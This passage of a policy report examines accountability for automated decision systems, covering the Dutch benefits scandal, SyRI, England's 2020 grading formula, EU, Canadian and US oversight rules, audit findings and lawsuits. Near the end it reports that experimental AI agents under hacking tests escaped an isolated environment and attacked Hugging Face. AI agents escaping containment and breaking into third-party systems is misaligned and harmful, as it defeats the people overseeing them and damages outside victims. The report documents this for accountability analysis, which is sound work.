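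A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, parliament for making such a harsh law, and the courts for upholding it. It also found that ministers had often given parliament late or incomplete information. Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he led the next government. Public prosecutors saw no sign of crimes by individual officials and declined to investigate the tax authority, partly because it had immunity as part of the state.

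The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and has recognised more than 40,000 parents. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), looked at fraud policy more widely and warned that something similar could happen again. Palmen became the junior minister for the compensation scheme in 2024.

#### The SyRI ruling

Another Dutch system, SyRI, ended without an inquiry. Constantino describes how it combined government records on work, fines, tax, housing, education and benefits, and reported people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups and two well-known writers sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated,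 and nobody outside the government could say whether SyRI used machine learning. The judges also did not consider the other safeguards sufficient.

The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The court asked whether the government had justified the system, so its ruling protected people whom SyRI might have accused in future. A parent appealing against a repayment order, by contrast, could usually contest only that order. The government did not appeal against the SyRI ruling.

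### England's 2020 school grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the overall spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The aim was reasonable, since teachers tend to predict higher grades than pupils achieve. For A-levels, the exams on which universities base their offers, teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual used a statistical formula to fit these rankings to each school's past results, adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams.

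Suppose 20 pupils took mathematics at a school where 5% of earlier candidates got the top grade and 5% failed. If this year's group had a similar record to those earlier candidates, the formula would give the top grade to the pupil ranked first and fail the pupil ranked last, whatever grades their teachers had submitted. An exceptional pupil at a school that had never had a top grade would probably not get one.

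When a school entered only a few pupils for a subject, there were too few past results to use, so Ofqual relied partly or wholly on the teachers' grades. These grades were more generous, and private schools have more small classes. The share of A* and A grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 points at comprehensives.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 280,000, and raised 2.2%. MPs on the Commons education committee had asked Ofqual in July to publish the formula so that others could examine it, but Ofqual did so only on results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered the help of two experts in the spring, but they declined to work under a confidentiality agreement that would have restricted what they could say afterwards. Pupils could not appeal directly against their teachers' ranking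 or the formula.

After days of protests and a similar reversal in Scotland, Ofqual and Williamson agreed on 17 August to let each pupil keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Some pupils had already lost a university place, and universities had to find room for thousands more students than planned. After the reversal, about 38% of entries had one of the top two grades, up from 25% the year before, which made those grades less useful for comparing pupils across years.

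Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the formula had done what his education secretary, Gavin Williamson, asked for. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the government removed the top civil servant at the education department. Williamson kept his post for another year and later received a knighthood. Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, told MPs that the basic mistake was thinking the public would ever accept grades awarded this way.

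### Why nobody stopped the schemes sooner

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | School grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Division of yearly income | Learned risk model and a strict legal rule | Statistical formula and teachers' rankings |
| What the government wanted | Savings | Less fraud | Stable grades |
| An early warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | An in-house lawyer, 2017 | MPs, July 2020 |
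| What forced the change | Court cases | MPs, journalists and parents | Protests |
| Time from that warning to the change | About five years | Two to three years | About five weeks |

In all three cases it was clear who held the relevant offices. Ministers had signed documents or given directions, and each agency had a head. Accountability failed mainly because these people did not have to give a true and complete answer to anyone who could stop them. Officials misled the Australian Ombudsman, Dutch ministers gave parliament incomplete information, and Ofqual withheld its formula until after it had used it. In Bovens's terms, there were actors and forums, but the forums' questioning of the actors did not work.

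The lack of named, responsible people also explains part of the failure. The two departments behind Robodebt each had reasons to leave the legal problem to the other, an ordinary bureaucratic case of the problem of many hands. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring families did not know who could explain the scores. Appointing one responsible director would have helped in both cases, but only a little if that director could mislead the Ombudsman or retire before anyone investigated.

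The grading scandal ended fastest, probably because it affected so many people at once rather than because its officials were better. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning and compared them with what their teachers had expected, and politicians wanted to please their parents. People received Robodebt notices individually, and many assumed that the mistake was their own. Because people affected by a system often cannot find one another, there is reason to publish how it treats them as a group, such as how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal. The Dutch government has since set up a public register of algorithms.

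Only one of these systems certainly used machine learning. The lessons about approval, legal advice and appeals also apply to systems that do, because they concern what officials did before and after the calculation. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, but its victims still could not understand their debts because the notices didn't explain it. Errors in a learned score are harder for an outsider to prove. One person's payslips were enough to show that Robodebt's averaging was wrong, but showing that a learned score treats foreigners worse takes many cases or access to the model.

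Inquiries give the fullest account of how automated government decisions come about, and sometimes they change what courts believe. In 2021 the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Many of the documents that later supported that allegation came out through the Royal Commission.

But inquiries start from a known disaster, and an old memo questioning a scheme's legality looks much more important once the scheme has collapsed. Witnesses in the Morrison investigation said that departments often disagreed about a proposal at first and settled the matter later. Nobody has counted how many schemes worked well after such a disagreement, which would require examining systems that have caused no scandal. If half of all successful schemes also began with a legal opinion that raised doubts, such an opinion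 would be a weaker warning sign than it appears in these reports, though still a good reason to seek further legal advice.

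## Oversight duties, public registers and compliance audits

Many governments now require organisations to assess an AI system's effects before using it, appoint people to oversee it, and describe it in a public register. The aim is to have a record of who knew what before a system fails, instead of relying on an inquiry to find out afterwards. These rules work only if somebody checks that organisations follow them, and the checks so far have found large gaps in compliance.

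### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for oversight (Article 14) and deployers to appoint competent overseers (Article 26). Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's rights (Article 27).

Article 14 leaves the form of oversight mostly open. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the provider can build it into the system or specify steps for the deployer to take. The Act fixes the number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the European Commission's text, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities, probably the most likely users of such systems, are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

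Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system in use. If the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. The deployer must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and a public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for a benefits office, because a claimant who learns of a mistake after eight months might find that the log no longer exists. Robodebt's debts went back about five years.

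The duty to give overseers competence, training and authority is easy to meet on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the overseer has ever stopped the system or what happened to her when she did.

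Article 27 requires an impact assessment, a documented review of whom a system may harm and how the deployer will prevent it. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance have to carry one out before first using a high-risk system. (Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.) European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things to describe:

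- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms they may suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The benefits office with the fraud model would therefore have to write down that honest households may lose their income, and say how it would restore the money. It would have to send the results to the regulator but would not need the regulator's approval. The Act sets no limit on how many payments may be wrongly stopped. Ben Green's main demand was evidence that overseers catch errors, but the Act only requires the office to describe its oversight.

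#### The postponement to 2027 and 2030

None of these three articles applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as education, hiring and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

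Providers and deployers of systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect have to comply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline already in the original Act. A welfare ministry that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 can therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements.

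This grace period applies to types of system rather than to individual copies. If a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that tool to private employers afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design. Providers therefore have a reason not to change an old design, even to make it safer.

The amendment also softened the Act's general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

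### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

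Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can argue that it doesn't apply if a clerk approves every output. European data protection authorities have said that a token review does not count and that the reviewer must be able to change the decision. But applicants seldom know how long the clerk spent on their file.

Companies can also try to avoid oversight duties by splitting the work between them. A German woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but called the weights a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

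The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges worried that if only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

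Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The same reasoning could reach a contractor that scores benefit claimants, if the contractor itself decides how to use their data. But if the contractor only follows the ministry's instructions, the ministry remains responsible under data protection law.

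The ruling gives no percentage at which a customer starts to "draw strongly" on a score, and a bank might try to avoid the ruling by approving a few low-scoring applicants each month. Counting refusals can also overstate the score's influence. In Dane County, commissioners made the decision the score recommended in about 70% of cases even when they couldn't see it. To measure that influence properly, a court would have to compare the bank's decisions with and without the score, which no claimant can do.

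In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A few months later, a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### Canada's impact score

The European rules mostly sort systems by what they are for. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, sorts them by a score. Before using a system, the department answers about a hundred questions. Some concern risk, such as whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether the effects can be reversed and where the data comes from. Others concern precautions, such as consultation, tests for bias and a way to appeal. The share of possible risk points determines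 the system's level:

| Level | Share of possible risk points | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | No |
| II | 26% to 50% | No |
| III | 51% to 75% | Yes |
| IV | 76% or more | Yes |

Suppose a department wants a model to stop benefit payments automatically. The model gets 58% of the possible points, many of them because it affects poor households' income and uses data from other agencies. That puts it at Level III, so an official must make the final decision in each case.

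If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for its precautions, the directive cuts the risk score by 15%. The model's score then falls from 58% to about 49%, which is Level II, so the model may now stop payments without an official. A system that started at 75% would fall to about 64% and still need an official.

Rewarding precautions makes sense, since a good appeals process does reduce harm. But many of the points are for having a process or a document, and in this example earning enough of them removes the human decision altogether. Adding up points can also let harmless answers elsewhere offset one very serious risk.

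The directive makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for the assessment and requires the department to publish it. A critic can therefore look up how the department answered each question and ask that official why. But the department scores its own answers, so an optimistic official may arrive at a lower level than a cautious one would for the same system.

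### Named officials in the United States and Australia

US agencies also have to assess their high-impact uses of AI before deployment. A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave them a year to adopt a set of minimum practices. They must test each system, monitor it, train the people who run it, keep human oversight and offer an appeal. The impact assessment must include a review by somebody in the agency who did not build the system, and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. An agency that cannot comply has to stop using the system.

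The signature is a good idea, because an inspector or a congressional committee then knows whom to call. But the memorandum gives the agency's chief AI officer two conflicting jobs. The officer has to promote AI in the agency, and can also waive the minimum practices for a particular system if following them would increase risk overall or seriously impede important work. The officer has to explain each waiver in writing and report it to the White House budget office, but nobody outside the executive branch has to approve it.

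Australia has required most federal agencies to name an "accountable official" for AI since late 2024. This official must ensure that the agency follows the government's AI policy but doesn't have to answer for each system, and so could meet every requirement without being able to explain why a model flagged a particular family. A second version of the policy, in force since December 2025, phases in requirements for a named owner for each important use of AI, an internal register and impact assessments. The owner is more useful to question than the accountable official, provided the owner can also change or stop the system.

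### Who decides whether a rule applies

Most of these rules cover a system only if its output matters enough to a decision, and they define "enough" differently:

| Rule | When it covers a system |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or another organisation draws strongly on the score |
| US federal memorandum | The output is the principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
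| New York City's hiring law | The employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors |
| EU AI Act | The use is on the Act's list, unless the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision |

The organisation that would have to comply usually applies the test to itself first. It has an interest in the answer, and it is often the only one that knows how its staff use the output. As noted earlier, US agencies moved 32 uses out of the high-impact category, which shows how much these self-assessments can matter.

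The AI Act deals with the problem by requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt. A system that profiles individuals can't be exempt, so the fraud model would stay on the list. The original Act required each entry to include a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. The 2026 amendment removed the summary, so outsiders will be able to see which exemption a provider relied on but not why the provider thought it applied.

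### What the checks found

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied compliance rule for AI. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says that an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices.

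The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, which is why *Null Compliance* avoids calling it a bias audit.

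For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that their recruiters gave its output too little weight for the law to apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit turns out badly also has an incentive to decide that it is exempt.

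New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited how the city department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases. One company may account for more than one of these, but the gap is too wide to be explained by disagreement over a few borderline cases.

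DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both its complaint handling and its reviews. The department had received only two complaints in two years. DiNapoli's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), suggests that one reason is that applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them. If an employer breaks the law by posting no notice, applicants never learn that they have grounds to complain. The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations.

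#### Government registers

In the United Kingdom, central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024. A record describes what the tool does, who is responsible for it, how people oversee it and what risks the department has considered. Departments must publish one if the tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or interacts with the public directly. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the duty began. Departments published more records within weeks, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025. A 2023 National Audit Office survey had found that 32 of the 87 public bodies that replied were using AI. Some of that AI would not need a record, so these figures cannot show the rate of compliance.

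The Dutch audit office asked government organisations directly which AI systems they had, and could therefore compare their answers with the public register of algorithms. In its October 2024 report, 70 organisations listed 433 systems, including experiments. Only 5% were in the register, which was not yet compulsory, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. In 2022 the office examined nine government algorithms in depth, and six failed its basic requirements, which covered areas such as bias, data security and control over how the algorithm performed.

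Of these two Dutch exercises, the survey shows how much the register leaves out, and the nine close examinations show that a system can have an owner and paperwork and still fail. Citizens can learn from a register entry that a system exists, but an auditor has to test the system to find out whether it works properly.

The US inventory is much larger. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that 445 of the 3,611 uses agencies reported for 2025, or about 12%, were high-impact. The inventory has improved since December 2023, when Congress's audit office found that only 5 of 20 agencies with AI uses had supplied complete information about them. But the agencies write the entries and decide which uses are high-impact, so the inventory cannot show how many high-impact uses are missing from the 445.

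#### The worldwide picture

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) compared 135 countries using a survey by researchers in each one. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Where a country had a policy in force on a topic, the researchers found evidence that the government was carrying it out in only 55% of cases (45% in developing countries). Only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems, the lowest result among the measures of AI in public services. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, writes in a foreword that just 28 countries have set up independent oversight bodies.

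The researchers looked for public evidence, so a government that carries out its policies quietly would score too low. They also assessed policies rather than individual AI systems, and a country with excellent rules could still run a bad fraud-detection model. The index may overstate Europe's protections, because its data end in September 2025 and the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems ten months later. Dhar credits the Act with about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained since the first edition.

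### Records that others can check

An auditor can only examine what an organisation has kept. For a single decision, a usable record would include the version of the model, the information it received, its output, what the overseer saw, how long she spent on the case and what she decided. Keeping the inputs and outputs matters more with a purchased language model than with a simple risk score, because the developer may withdraw the version in use within a year or two, and the organisation could not run it again.

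Some reformers want offices to monitor how often staff override a system. That rate alone can't distinguish careful checking from rubber-stamping, so an office could also check a sample of the outputs that staff accepted. Suppose a second caseworker, who can't see the model's advice, decides 200 of those cases afresh and finds 12 mistakes. About 6% of accepted outputs are then wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 3.5% to 10%. If staff almost never override the system, an error rate like that shows that their checking has failed. The review would take a few weeks' work, and the office could repeat it after each update to the system.

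Caputo wants American agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they use in official decisions, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He would also treat some updates like changes to a regulation. If a supplier's update made the fraud model flag 700 households instead of 556, the office would have changed its policy without anyone deciding to. Caputo's rule might require the office to consult the public, or at least give reasons, first. In return, courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

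A judge who defers to an audit needs some assurance that the auditor would have found a problem. In New York, city officials found one problem where the state's auditors found 17. Before deferring, courts could reasonably ask for proof that an auditor can find problems, for instance by having a second auditor repeat part of the work.

Claimants rarely see any of these records and instead get a letter explaining the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) proposes checking such letters automatically. A language model translates the rules for a benefit into logical conditions, and a separate program tests whether the reasons in the letter are consistent with those conditions and the facts of the case. If a letter refuses food aid because a household earns too much, but the household earns $1,900 and the legal limit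 is $2,000, the program reports a contradiction and identifies the rule.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried this check on 50 appeals over CalFresh, California's food aid programme, and found explanations that seemed reasonable to a reader but did not satisfy the law. Because the sample included only appeals, it can't be used to estimate how common faulty letters are. They also acknowledge that a faulty letter may accompany a correct decision. If the language model mistranslates a rule, every check that uses the rule will repeat the mistake, so a lawyer would need to approve the translation. An agency could still run the check before it posts a letter, when mistakes are easy to correct.

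### Evaluators inside AI companies

Deployers can't see how a developer trains and tests its most capable models, and outside auditors usually see only what the developer gives them. A developer could let independent evaluators work inside the company, but this would help outsiders only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings.

An evaluator's report might reveal legitimate company secrets or a security weakness that criminals could use, so a developer would probably want the right to remove passages or delay publication. But readers can't judge whether a missing passage mattered, and a warning published a month after a model's release comes too late to affect the release. Evaluators could help readers judge the removals by stating how many passages the company removed and why.

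Evaluators who work in a company by invitation can only persuade it or embarrass it. American regulators, by contrast, station examiners inside large banks. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices.

The EU has brought its AI Office's powers closer to a bank regulator's. Under the 2026 amendment, the office supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and courts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office can inspect remotely or on site. It can charge a developer that refuses an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal. It must also publish its decisions on violations and fines, including the company's name.

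## Lawsuits and enforcement actions

A court can order a company to hand over records, require its staff to testify under oath and make it pay, which most of the auditors and evaluators described above cannot do. Courts have so far been reluctant to let organisations shift responsibility onto software or its users. But they have decided few AI cases on the merits, and many of the best-known claims are still only allegations.

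### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, but refused to refund the difference.

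In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer reasonable care to be accurate and had not taken it. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

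It was Rivers who called Air Canada's chatbot a separate legal entity, in describing the airline's argument, though people often attribute the phrase to Air Canada. The airline had said that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

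The Air Canada ruling is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline was represented by an employee who did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been a simple script. A company that had tested a language model thoroughly, and could show that it misinformed only one customer in 50,000, would have a better defence against a negligence claim.

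### Workday and its customers

Workday sells software that more than 11,500 organisations use, partly to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Because he sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down, the court first had to decide whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring.

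In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and in July she let that theory proceed. An agent can itself be liable if an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting candidates. According to Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, Lin relied on the allegation that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

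The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The remaining theory was disparate impact, which holds that a practice can unlawfully disadvantage a group even if nobody meant it to. This theory suits cases about software because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that an engineer was prejudiced.

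Lin, like the European court that ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores, looked at what the software contributed to the decision. But the distinction between rote and active software may let a supplier look less like an agent by having each customer choose the settings. Responsibility then moves to a personnel office that may not understand them.

Workday now uses that variety as a defence. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on the court filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent, which makes the problem of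 many hands a procedural argument. If the argument succeeds, few applicants will have a claim large enough to pay for a lawsuit of their own.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since Lin provisionally allowed them to in May 2025. To qualify, they must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Applicants can hardly provide that evidence themselves, because employers seldom mention in rejection letters which features they had switched on.

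Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. The feature could still have hurt older applicants. If employers without it reject 90% of older applicants and employers with it reject 95%, applicants will report mostly rejections from both, even though the feature has halved their chances. The plaintiffs need rejection rates by age, but Workday says the data they obtained contains no ages.

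Lin has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The age claim was still pending in November. In June Lin also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit* (2026), although Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover applicants based elsewhere.

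### Insurers and their doctors

Health insurers accused of automating refusals reply that people make the decisions. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days, and his family paid about $150,000 over the next year, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict override doctors' judgement. The program estimates how long a patient will need care. UnitedHealth says that it only guides staff and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the federal scheme for older people.

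In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaces state law on those points. The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, because the insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, and the account of how UnitedHealth used the program remains an allegation.

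Patients also sued Cigna over the 1.2-second reviews described earlier. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. The patients say that their plans required a medical director to make the decision, and that signing off on a computer's list in batches does not meet that requirement.

Contract is a weak basis for holding an insurer to account, because the surviving claims depend on what the documents promised about who would decide, and an insurer can change that wording next year. A statute that requires a qualified person to read the file would be harder for an insurer to avoid.

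The Lokken complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed, which is its most often quoted figure, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. In 10,000 denials, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody can infer the error rate for the other 9,980 from these, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the low rate of appeal is a reason for a regulator to examine a random sample of denials.

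### Tesla and its driver

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system turned on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled. The case against Tesla went to trial, and in August 2025 the jury found the company 33% responsible. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla owed about $43 million of it because each defendant in Florida normally pays only its own share. Under the European product liability rules, a manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims the whole amount. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total the company faces to $243 million.

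The plaintiffs argued that the car also needed a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by business groups, replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that the extra braking could itself cause crashes, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It says the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding others.

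The point about braking is fair, since a car that stops for imaginary hazards endangers whoever is behind it. The argument is weaker for the other two features, because Cadillac had been selling a car since 2017 that limited hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera. Nobody knows whether McGee would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, but the jury could reasonably think it less likely.

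Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In July, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would cut the total to about $170 million. Tesla's appeal was pending in August.

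Electrek also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without such data, a jury has little evidence besides the driver's memory, and it can easily blame a driver who remembers bending down for his phone.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Uthmeier had sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, five weeks before he came to Tesla's aid. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier alleges that they advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither, and that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it. He relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade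 practices and on public nuisance, and wants the court to stop these practices and award money.

To hold a chief executive personally liable for a company's wrongdoing under American law, a plaintiff normally has to show that the executive took part in it or directed it. Uthmeier therefore alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, approved the deceptive conduct and profited from it. If Uthmeier proves this, Altman could be personally liable. But companies can often reimburse or insure their executives, so the larger effect may be that Altman has to testify about particular decisions.

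*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by November. In October, OpenAI responded to those suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

### California and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Agents running on the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

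A coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI in August (City & State PA, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit appears to be the first by an American state over the Hugging Face attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

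#### What Bonta alleges

Bonta sets out his case in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Its central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He gives several reasons:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
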